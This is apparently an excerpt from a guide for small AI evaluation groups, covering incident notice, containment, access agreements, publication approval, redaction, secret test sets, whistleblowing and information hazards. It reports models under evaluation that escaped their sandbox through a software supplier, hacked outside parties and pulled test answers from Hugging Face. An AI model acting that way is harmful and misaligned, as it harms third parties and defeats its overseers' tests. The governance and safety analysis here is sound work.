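| Notice between developers and evaluators | AISI told OpenAI on August 3 | Anthropic told Irregular on July 27; Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 |
| Notice to those affected | AISI told GitHub before publishing, and contacted others | Anthropic notified the organizations from July 27 |
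| Public disclosure | August 4 | Anthropic on July 30, OpenAI on August 4, Meta on August 5 |

An evaluator should probably send the developer a short warning on the first day and the details later, because a developer can start checking as soon as it hears that one of its models may have attacked someone. But AISI waited six days before telling OpenAI, which gave AISI time to establish what had happened. The access agreement may set its own deadline.

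Irregular also had a confidentiality problem, because it had to warn OpenAI about a fault that a competitor had discovered. It delayed its public statement until its customers had made theirs. An evaluator with strict information barriers should have a warning ready that describes the faulty environment without naming the client or model that exposed it. Irregular also recommends agreeing in advance on how to share transcripts and other evidence.

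Evaluators may later have to account for their decisions to public authorities. In the letter to Meta, the senator asked for a time-stamped account of the incident, the model's full instructions, and the name of whoever could approve reduced safeguards, and also asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency. A small evaluator could answer such questions much more easily if it recorded this information as it worked.

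### What had changed by December 2026

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. It promised tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations. By October 1 it had done all three, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI described these steps as the first phase of the work.

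OpenAI said in August that it would review how it identifies risky outside tests and agrees on their scope. The review would also cover requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and the company's expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. The company does not appear to have published the results.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new process for containing them. Irregular also said it was expanding manual review and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. In August it promised a white paper on best practices, which had apparently not come out by early December.

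Anthropic had resumed outside hacking tests under its new rules by August 31. Anthropic and AISI both planned independent reviews by METR, and Anthropic planned to give METR access to every transcript. METR has said only that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Realism, and what a smaller group can manage

Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it. Without access, a model might fail because it lacks a tool that any attacker could download, and the evaluator would underestimate the danger.

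Outside access can also spoil a test's results. OpenAI's models obtained the answers to their test from Hugging Face, so a high score would have shown that they could steal answers, which is alarming but isn't what the test was supposed to measure. At AISI, agents used what earlier agents had left online, so their runs were no longer independent.

As a compromise, evaluators can give the model copies of common tools or access to a short list of permitted sites. They also need to secure these arrangements, because OpenAI's models escaped through a program that supplied software, and Moonshot's allowlist permitted too much.

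It makes sense to run the closed test first. If the model succeeds, the evaluator has learned that it is dangerous without connecting it to anything. Internet access is worth considering only if the model fails and the missing tools could plausibly explain the failure. The question of internet access may come up again with harder tests. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built.

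AISI is a government body with a security team and access to national experts. Irregular is a well-funded specialist firm, but it learned of the intrusions from a much larger client that could search 141,006 runs. A group of 10 people may have nobody watching its network traffic, so a similar incident could continue until a victim complained.

A small group has fewer runs to check. Two people with an automated scanner could probably review 122 transcripts in a few days, though the review would come too late to stop an attack. The group can also set up a closed network, use fake credentials and check connections before each run. Live monitoring of a model on the open internet is much harder to staff. Anthropic says it will work with evaluators that need internet access to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. If a small group can't do that, it should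 leave internet-connected tests of reduced-safeguard models to a group that can.

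## What access agreements with AI companies require

A group's contract with the developer largely determines whether it may run a risky test and whom it must call when a run goes wrong. If an eight-person evaluator gets three weeks with an unreleased model, the scope clause sets which version it may use, which tests it may run, and which staff may log in. A confidentiality clause defines what the staff must keep secret, and a security clause sets how they must protect it. A publication clause determines whether the developer can read, delay, cut or stop their report.

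The agreement also needs at least two end dates, because access may end after three weeks while the duty of confidentiality lasts for years. A breach-notice clause sets how quickly the evaluator must report a security failure. It should also define a failure, since the parties may disagree about near misses like METR's exposed query tool, which had a bug that apparently nobody exploited.

The last part of the agreement covers returning or deleting data. An evaluator needs transcripts to answer critics who dispute its findings, but any it keeps could be stolen in a later break-in. A reasonable compromise is to keep the transcripts that support published claims and delete the rest on a fixed date.

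### The clauses OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes three excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The excerpts probably come from more than one agreement, because their rules differ slightly and two use "Supplier" for the tester, while the third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party".

Under the first excerpt, the tester may use its work for research, teaching and academic publication on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI must review and approve the publication in writing. The approval requirement applies even if the draft contains nothing confidential. The excerpt sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing.

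Confidential information here includes non-public models, their outputs, and anything the tester made or discovered by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. If a tester evaluates a model in May and OpenAI releases it in June, the transcripts no longer fall under this definition in July. But the definition covers each version and snapshot separately, so transcripts from an early checkpoint, or from a version without safeguards, would stay confidential after the launch.

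The second excerpt is broader. It makes all of the tester's work product confidential, along with the terms of the agreement and any non-public information about OpenAI's business, customers or technology. It exempts information that is already public, that the tester can show it already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else. The tester may use confidential information only to do the work for OpenAI, and must take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect it, including procedures to minimize unauthorized use. Depending on who decides what is reasonable, that could mean METR's four layers of protection or just a shared folder with a strong password.

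The third excerpt is the most favorable to the tester. It ends the duty of secrecy two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. If OpenAI shared a release date in March 2026, the tester could repeat it in March 2028, when it would no longer matter, but might never be free to reveal a training method. The exception probably covers much of what a competitor would want, and a small evaluator would need a lawyer to determine which of its old files still contain trade secrets.

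The third excerpt also lifts confidentiality from findings in a non-commercial research publication if they came from a version that OpenAI had made generally available. Such findings don't seem to need written approval, since that is an alternative way to qualify, but they do need it under the first excerpt. Testers who have read OpenAI's post therefore still have to check which wording their own contract uses.

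None of the excerpts contains a deadline for reporting a breach or a rule on returning data. The full agreements may well have both, since OpenAI published only the parts about confidentiality and publication.

### How other terms compare

Terms for researchers with less access can fit on a page. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) covered safety researchers who wanted to try models such as o3-mini before release. The researchers could use the models only for safety research and could not share their access. They also could not distill the models, try to extract OpenAI's technology or train another model on the outputs. OpenAI could review their prompts and the models' answers to enforce these rules, and could withdraw features without notice. The terms added no publication review to OpenAI's ordinary business terms, which also applied.

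Terms have varied a great deal even for METR, the evaluator whose arrangements are best documented.

| Work | The company's power over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) | Review and approval | METR made some redactions, none affecting its conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (2026) | Approval of any non-public evidence, but no editorial control | METR published a public report and gave each company a private one |
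| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment (October 2026) | Veto over publication, and redaction of any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI research acceleration at Anthropic (November 2026) | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Lucas Sato listed the GPT-5 redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. They covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had given the company. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the models' chains of thought and to non-public evidence from all four companies. This access gives some idea of the terms Google has accepted, at least in one joint exercise.

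In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and expected later work to have different terms. Anthropic could have stopped publication, but it asked only for minor changes, and the conclusions did not change. Anthropic had less formal power over METR's acceleration assessment, published about two weeks later, but cut far more from it, most likely because METR had seen much more sensitive material by then. A company's formal rights are therefore a poor guide to how much of a report it will remove.

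OpenAI's terms have been changing too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles in September, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. In November, OpenAI signed agreements that let staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and disclosure periods before publication.

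Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce's staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation. This scope is much narrower than the "employee-level access" Sam Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible groups without being forced to. The narrow scope does have a security advantage, because it limits the sensitive information that Transluce could leak.

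### Who bears the controls that RUSI recommends

The RUSI taskforce matched its risk categories with technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigned each group of controls to the developer or to both parties.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs; secure hardware for access to parameters | Session logs; storage rules for transcripts; staff screening | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
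| Capability reconstruction | Access limited to the task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Non-compete terms; ban on collecting outputs for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Sandboxed further training | Time-limited testing; coordinated disclosure | Responsible-disclosure agreement |
| Weaponization | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Vetting of evaluators | Prompt notice of dangerous capabilities; protection for good-faith research |
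| Accidental exposure | Secure environments; tools that detect data leaving | Security training; plans for unexpected discoveries | Notice of incidents; joint security standards |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor login; hardware keys; least privilege | Training; monitoring for unusual use | Notice of breaches; security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry of credentials | Regular access checks; offboarding | End dates; search for dormant accounts |

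Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for every contract term. The two also share responsibility for procedures, except those against capability reconstruction, which fall to the developer, so the evaluator is never solely responsible for a measure.

The table seems to assign evaluators too little responsibility for credentials and accidental exposure. A developer can require a hardware security key for its own login page, but it can't make an evaluator's staff use one for the evaluator's email or file storage. The key that METR lost in March was on a researcher's personal server, where the only technical control the developer could have applied was a limit on the key itself. An evaluator should treat both credentials and accidental exposure as its own responsibility.

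The table also omits model manipulation, although the taskforce rated the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access. An agreement that allows further training should at least specify where the altered model may run and who deletes it afterward.

The contract terms on non-competition and security assessments need careful drafting. A broad non-compete clause could stop an evaluator from working for a second developer, and evaluators that serve several developers are best placed to compare them. The clause should only forbid using one company's secrets to help another. A security assessment before access is reasonable, but if five developers each send a different questionnaire, a small group could spend weeks filling them in. Hurel and colleagues found no international standard for third-party access when they wrote, and described security expectations as inconsistent.

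### The European code and AEF-1

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta declined. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories should generally have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. A company can skip this evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

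After releasing a model, a signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought. The signatory may choose evaluators by published criteria and set different security requirements for each kind of access.

The code also bars companies that sign it from retaliating, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they found. This protection applies only if the evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and if they follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary,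 for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

Thirty business days is about six weeks. OpenAI's first excerpt has no limit. But the code's limit applies to evaluators who test models already on the market, so a group with pre-release access can't rely on it unless its contract includes a similar limit.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, for the conditions of third-party evaluations. It doesn't bind developers that haven't agreed to it. A small group could avoid some negotiation by asking the developer to write the standard into the contract.

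### Does publication approval undermine independence?

The argument against publication approval is that it makes a favorable report weaker evidence of safety. The public learns about an evaluation mainly from what the evaluator publishes. The developer can block or cut that publication, and it has a commercial reason to do so when the findings are unfavorable. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also soften its draft before the developer reads it. Readers can't correct for any of this because they don't see what is missing.

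As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 of 100 evaluations find a serious problem, and developers remove the problem from 10 of the reports. Readers then see 80 clean reports, 10 of which omit a serious problem, so any clean report has a one-in-eight chance of being misleading. If evaluators could add a sentence saying that a redaction had affected their findings, readers would know which 10 reports to distrust, even without learning what was removed.

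The companies reply that they aren't judging the conclusions. OpenAI says its review ensures confidentiality and factual accuracy, and names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Another argument for review is practical: companies would share much less if they couldn't check what was about to become public.

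The practical argument supports letting the company check drafts, but it doesn't justify unlimited approval. A contract could give the company 20 business days to mark confidential passages and suggest corrections, and leave all other decisions to the evaluator. OpenAI's stated purpose is narrower than the power in its first excerpt, and in a dispute an evaluator could rely only on the contract. "Factual accuracy" can also be interpreted too broadly. If an evaluator writes that a model "tried to deceive" its testers and the company prefers "gave an incorrect answer", both may sincerely believe they are correcting an error.

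The reports that OpenAI lists show that evaluators can publish even when they need approval. The list can't show how often the approval requirement prevents publication, because it wouldn't include blocked reports. Self-censorship is even harder to measure, because an evaluator that dropped a sentence expecting an argument might not remember doing so.

Besides the need for approval, other ties to a company can threaten an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who are free to publish may still have no useful findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

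### METR's November assessment as a test

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a good test of access agreements, because the stakes were high and Anthropic used its redaction rights heavily. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model usage for the work.

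METR explained at the top of the assessment that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. It then quoted Anthropic's description of the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A table listed the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR said this table and its notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

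METR's conclusions were unflattering to Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

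METR also disclosed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speed-up. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August described it as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could presumably have redacted all of this as non-public information, and its choice not to is fairly good evidence that it wasn't using redaction simply to avoid embarrassment.

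Readers could not check METR's finding that AI progress had sped up, because the evidence METR found most persuasive was not public. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. A skeptic could use the public evidence to argue that the speed-up was small, and METR could not cite the unpublished evidence in response.

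In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to make. Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might stop research from accelerating further. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were acceptable in exchange for getting the report at all.

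The argument against approval is partly right in this case. METR's conclusions seem to have been its own, and readers knew that evidence was missing, which removes the worst problem in the example of the 100 reports. But the evaluator's independence is of limited use to outsiders who still have to trust its judgment. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish their evidence partly so that companies can learn from one another's safety practices, since talking privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Anthropic redacted material to keep competitors from learning things that would make them faster. Some evidence would both teach competitors about safety and make them faster, and a contract alone can't resolve that conflict.

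A report without redactions may still rest on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, had no redactions to comment on. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarized, and METR did not assess whether omitting the details was appropriate. An evaluator's right to disclose redactions should therefore also cover evidence that the company never included in the public draft.

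### Keeping the tests secret from the company

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions and methods secret from the developer. Questions that a developer has seen may end up in its training data, even if nobody intends to cheat. A developer that knows an evaluator looks for deception by planting a certain kind of false document could train a model to behave well around such documents.

Mutual privacy means that the evaluator can't learn more about the model than it needs, and the developer can't learn the tests. Ordinary API access provides only the first protection, because every prompt goes to the developer's servers. OpenAI says it has provided zero data retention to evaluators "where needed". This helps if the developer keeps its promise, but the evaluator usually can't verify that.

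OpenAI's published excerpts protect the company's information much better than the evaluator's. An evaluator can share a question written before the contract began, because information the evaluator already had is exempt from the duty of secrecy, but this exemption doesn't stop OpenAI from using the question. A question written during the project might count as work product, and the first excerpt allows for agreements in which OpenAI owns that work and licenses it back to the evaluator. Under the early-access terms, OpenAI could use any feedback without restriction.

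The European code gives evaluators stronger protection. When independent evaluators test a released model, signatories may use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on the inputs or outputs without the evaluators' permission. A small group could ask for the same promise when it tests a model before release. It can also withhold some questions and use them on a later model, or through an ordinary customer account after the launch. If the model does much better on the questions the company has seen than on the withheld ones, the evaluator has reason to suspect a leak.

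Confidentiality is harder to protect when evaluators work inside a company. Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and office space, so Anthropic's security staff might be able to read METR's draft findings and interview notes unless the agreement prevents it. An employee who doubts a safety decision may be reluctant to say so to an evaluator typing on a company laptop. The agreement should specify who can read those notes and under what circumstances. The company has a legitimate reason to monitor its machines for data theft, but that monitoring doesn't require managers to see who told METR what.

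### Court orders and subpoenas

A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally excuse anyone from complying with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. OpenAI's third excerpt allows disclosures required by law or court order. The tester must first make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (a court order restricting who may see the material), and allow OpenAI to take part in the proceedings.

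The steps an access agreement requires when someone makes a legal demand for a developer's information are reasonable for a large company but expensive for a group of eight. Suppose a plaintiff suing one developer demands all of an evaluator's correspondence about unreleased models, and the files also contain secrets of three other developers, each with its own contract. The evaluator would have to warn all four, probably within days, without revealing any developer's secrets to the others. Small groups should ask each developer to pay the legal costs of protecting its information, and should keep each developer's material separate so that a lawyer can find it quickly.

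In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, NBC News reported that October. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had served him a subpoena at his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was involved in or funding the groups' campaigns, but Calvin saw the subpoena as intimidation.

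These were mostly advocacy and watchdog groups, and the dispute had nothing to do with access to models. But messages with former employees can identify a confidential source. For a policy group, a lawsuit may be more likely than a foreign spy to expose that source, and encryption won't help if a court orders the group to unlock the file.

A group that routinely deletes old messages has fewer records to hand over in litigation, but it has to follow its deletion schedule before a dispute arises. Once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, US law generally requires it to preserve relevant documents. That duty overrides a clause requiring it to delete a developer's data at the end of a project, so the clause should include an exception for legal holds.

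Outsiders sometimes want to compel disclosure because redaction has left them with too little information. After METR's November assessment, Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full details. That would let legislators see the evidence without METR breaking its agreement. Congress could also subpoena METR, but subpoenaing the company is fairer, since evaluators will get less access if companies see them as an easy way for others to obtain documents.

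### When secrecy conflicts with reporting a danger

The exception for court orders covers only disclosures that the law requires. OpenAI's published excerpts include no exception for an evaluator that wants to warn the authorities voluntarily. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model gives workable help with a biological weapon, but OpenAI disagrees about the severity and plans to launch within days. The finding is confidential because it came from a non-public model. Sharing it with a government agency without OpenAI's approval would appear to breach the agreement.

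The RUSI controls don't solve this. They would require the evaluator to report dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours, but only to the developer, which in this example already knows about them. Their protection for good-faith research might help if the contract counts a report to the government as part of the research.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people, including contractors, who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect people who report a danger that isn't illegal, and many AI dangers aren't clearly illegal. California's SB 53 protects certain whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks, but its rules are written for employees of AI developers, so they probably don't cover an outside evaluator's staff.

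The evaluator and the company should agree before testing begins on when the evaluator may report a danger to the government. The agreement could let the evaluator report a serious and urgent danger, in confidence, to a named agency such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or Britain's AISI. The evaluator would tell the company first and give it a day or two to respond, unless the delay would be dangerous. It would share only what the agency needed to judge the risk. An evaluator that sent the government a false alarm would have trouble getting access to other companies, which might reassure a company worried that the clause would be used too readily.

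If the company refuses such a clause, a small group could ask for the right to state publicly that it has ended an evaluation early and disagrees with the company's risk assessment. The statement would reveal no technical detail, but competitors and attackers would learn from it that there was something to look for. If the company refuses both, the group should decide before signing what it would do in the Monday example, and take legal advice, because there won't be time over the weekend.

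## Deciding which dangerous-capability findings to publish

Access agreements mainly protect the developer's secrets, so an evaluator may be free to publish a finding that would help someone hurt people. The evaluator then has to judge the danger for itself. Most written guidance on this concerns biology and chemistry, though much of the reasoning also applies to hacking.

### What makes information hazardous

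*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. A correction may limit the damage from dangerous false information, but a working recipe for a pathogen has no error to correct.

Bostrom's definition of "information hazard" includes trade secrets, because a company loses out when a rival gets its intellectual property. For decisions about publication, it's more useful to reserve the term for dangers to the public, which remain even if a secret's owner agrees to release it. An unpatched software flaw is such a danger only until people install a fix, so whoever finds it may need to keep quiet for just a few weeks, but there is no similar fix for knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Leaking a test question mostly makes the test less useful.

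One document can belong to several of these categories. For example, if a test question about making a weapon leaked with its answer key, it would spoil the test and could also help an attacker.

Bostrom also separated hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard is specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without details, because a capable person can work them out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. Even a policy group that has never handled an unreleased model could create an attention hazard by ranking ten published ways to misuse AI from easiest to hardest, which would spare an attacker from comparing them.

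### Four layers of a finding

An evaluator can decide separately whether to publish that a dangerous capability exists, how strong it is, the method used to elicit it, and the harmful content the model produced.

Organizations can usually publish the fact that a capability exists. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, spent a week testing two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters off. It reported that they scored above all the human experts on its fixed question sets. After results like that, a report that another leading model knows a lot of biology gives an attacker little new information. An exception would be a finding that confirmed a specific threat nobody had thought of.

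Withholding a result can also reveal it, because readers will guess why a group published biology results for four models but not for a fifth. A group can reduce this risk by settling on a standard public summary before testing begins and using it whatever the result.

The measured level of a dangerous capability is usually safe to publish and useful to policymakers and other developers, but a score alone can mislead them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology tests no longer provided useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult ones. A rise from 90% to 93% could therefore be trivial or alarming, depending on which additional questions the model got right. SecureBio told readers that its results on longer, multistep tasks were strong but less conclusive.

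The method used to draw out a dangerous capability might be a set of prompts, extra tools or further training. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, even though developers have a common interest in some of the research on assessing those capabilities. The developer needs the method to reproduce the problem, and a few trusted evaluators may need it to check the result. An attacker could use the method immediately, possibly on other models.

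Very few people need the harmful content. The developer may want some transcripts to build a filter, and a government specialist may need to see the model's instructions to judge whether they would work. Other researchers usually need only a description, and the evaluator should consider deleting any harmful content it doesn't need as evidence.

### The case for withholding

The argument for withholding a finding depends on an attacker learning something useful from it. When anyone can use the model, an attacker often wouldn't, because they can ask the model themselves. They are more likely to learn something useful from a method that took specialists three weeks to develop.

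Another premise is that attackers would gain more than defenders. An attacker can try a published method the same evening, while a defender may need months to build a better filter or change how laboratories screen orders. But defenders far outnumber attackers, and an evaluator can't warn them all privately because it doesn't know who they are. The premise therefore depends on whether defenders could act on the information and whether the few who most need it are easy to identify.

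Publication is irreversible, whereas a group that withholds a finding can still publish it later. This is a good reason to wait when in doubt, but waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a developer releases a model's parameters during the delay, it can't take them back, and a warning published afterward will be less useful.

Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An evaluator that withholds a method should say so briefly, without hinting at how frightening the method is.

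### The case for publishing

Publishing a finding can help defenders the evaluator has never heard of, such as a hospital laboratory or a small AI company that recognizes a weakness in its own systems. If the evaluator tells only the developer and the government, they will sometimes pass on the warning, but both have other priorities and may not know who else is affected.

Publication also helps the public hold developers accountable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's framework that let the company decide what to tell the government about a model with critical capabilities and didn't commit the company to publishing evaluation reports. If evaluators also say nothing, the public has to rely on the company's own account. Accountability requires publishing the conclusion and enough evidence to believe it, but not instructions for reproducing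 the result. People will disagree about how much evidence is enough.

Replication is a stronger reason to publish details. An evaluator may overstate a danger because of a bad answer key, or miss it because of poor prompting, and other researchers can find such mistakes only if they know what the evaluator did. A few trusted groups could replicate the work in private, but they may have trained in the same places and share the same assumptions, so a private check is weaker than a public one.

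Finally, policymakers need time to prepare. An evaluator could brief them confidentially, which may be enough if an agency already has the power to act. But a legislator who needs to win votes for a new law can't easily cite a secret briefing, and briefing one government doesn't warn the others.

Most of the arguments for publishing support disclosing that the capability exists, how strong it is, and a fair description of the test. The arguments for withholding are strongest for the harmful content. The method is the hard case, because it is what people replicating the work most need, but an attacker could use it too.

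### The unilateralist's curse

A group that decides to withhold a finding may not be the only one that has it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem, the unilateralist's curse, that can arise when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone. Everyone's judgment is slightly off, in different directions, and the person who most overestimates the benefits goes ahead.

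If *N* groups hold the same dangerous finding, and each independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five groups and a 10% chance of error, all five withhold the finding about 59% of the time (0.9^5), which leaves a 41% chance that at least one publishes it, even if none of them is reckless. With ten groups, the chance is 65%.

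Deciding jointly changes the odds a great deal. The table assumes that each of the five groups also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe finding dangerous.

| How the five groups decide | Chance that a dangerous finding gets out | Chance that a safe finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One group decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
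| Any group can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

If any group can veto publication, the most cautious group decides for everyone, and findings that should be published are likely to be withheld. A majority vote works best by far. Even an arbitrary rule helps, as Bostrom and colleagues show with the example of letting the tallest person decide.

The figures for voting are optimistic because they assume independent mistakes. If all five groups relied on the same biosecurity adviser, who was wrong 10% of the time, they would all be wrong in the same cases and a vote wouldn't help. But discussion can improve each group's judgment. One group may know that the method is already circulating on a forum, and another may have found that it works on three other models.

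Consulting other groups about whether to publish a finding carries some risk, because explaining a dangerous method spreads it. Contracts may also forbid the conversation, and a group may not know who else has the finding. It can still ask general questions, such as whether others would publish a way around a safeguard before the developer has fixed the flaw. It could also ask a government institute that hears from several evaluators whether anyone else has reported something similar.

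A group that can't consult anyone can compensate by being more cautious. In a simple model by Bostrom and colleagues, each agent estimates an action's value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. If four agents each act whenever their estimate is above zero, at least one will take a harmful action with a true value of −1 about half the time. The best threshold for four agents in this model is about 1, which lowers that chance to about 9%. An action with a true value of +1 still happens about 94% of the time.

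A group can't measure the value of publishing a finding this precisely, but it can imagine that four other competent groups have had the same result for a month and none has published it. If that would change its mind about publishing, it should probably wait.

The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting alone have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought it wrong. They accept that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group, but suggest that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures.

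The objection matters to evaluators because the model assumes that everyone wants what is best for the public. If four of the five groups depend on a developer for access, they could vote to suppress a finding that embarrasses the developer. Evaluators should therefore consult one another before releasing methods or harmful content, where a mistake could help an attacker, but they shouldn't need one another's permission to report that a company's safety claim is wrong.

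### What current guidance recommends

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) gives the most detailed guidance on reporting. It is a standard for how developers describe chemical and biological tests in the reports they publish about their models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, including staff of METR and SecureBio, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

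STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people scored, and what the developer concluded. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all 28. For example, it has to give the number of questions, the uncertainty in the scores, which safeguards were active, and what result would have changed the conclusion.

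Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its report without losing points if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party about them. Hazardous details, according to McCaslin and colleagues, include how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to accomplish critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. STREAM also asks for a sample question and answer, but the developer may black out most of both as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. One of its invented examples leaves out the pathogen, the genetic changes and about 600 words of laboratory steps, but states that the question is of about average difficulty for the test.

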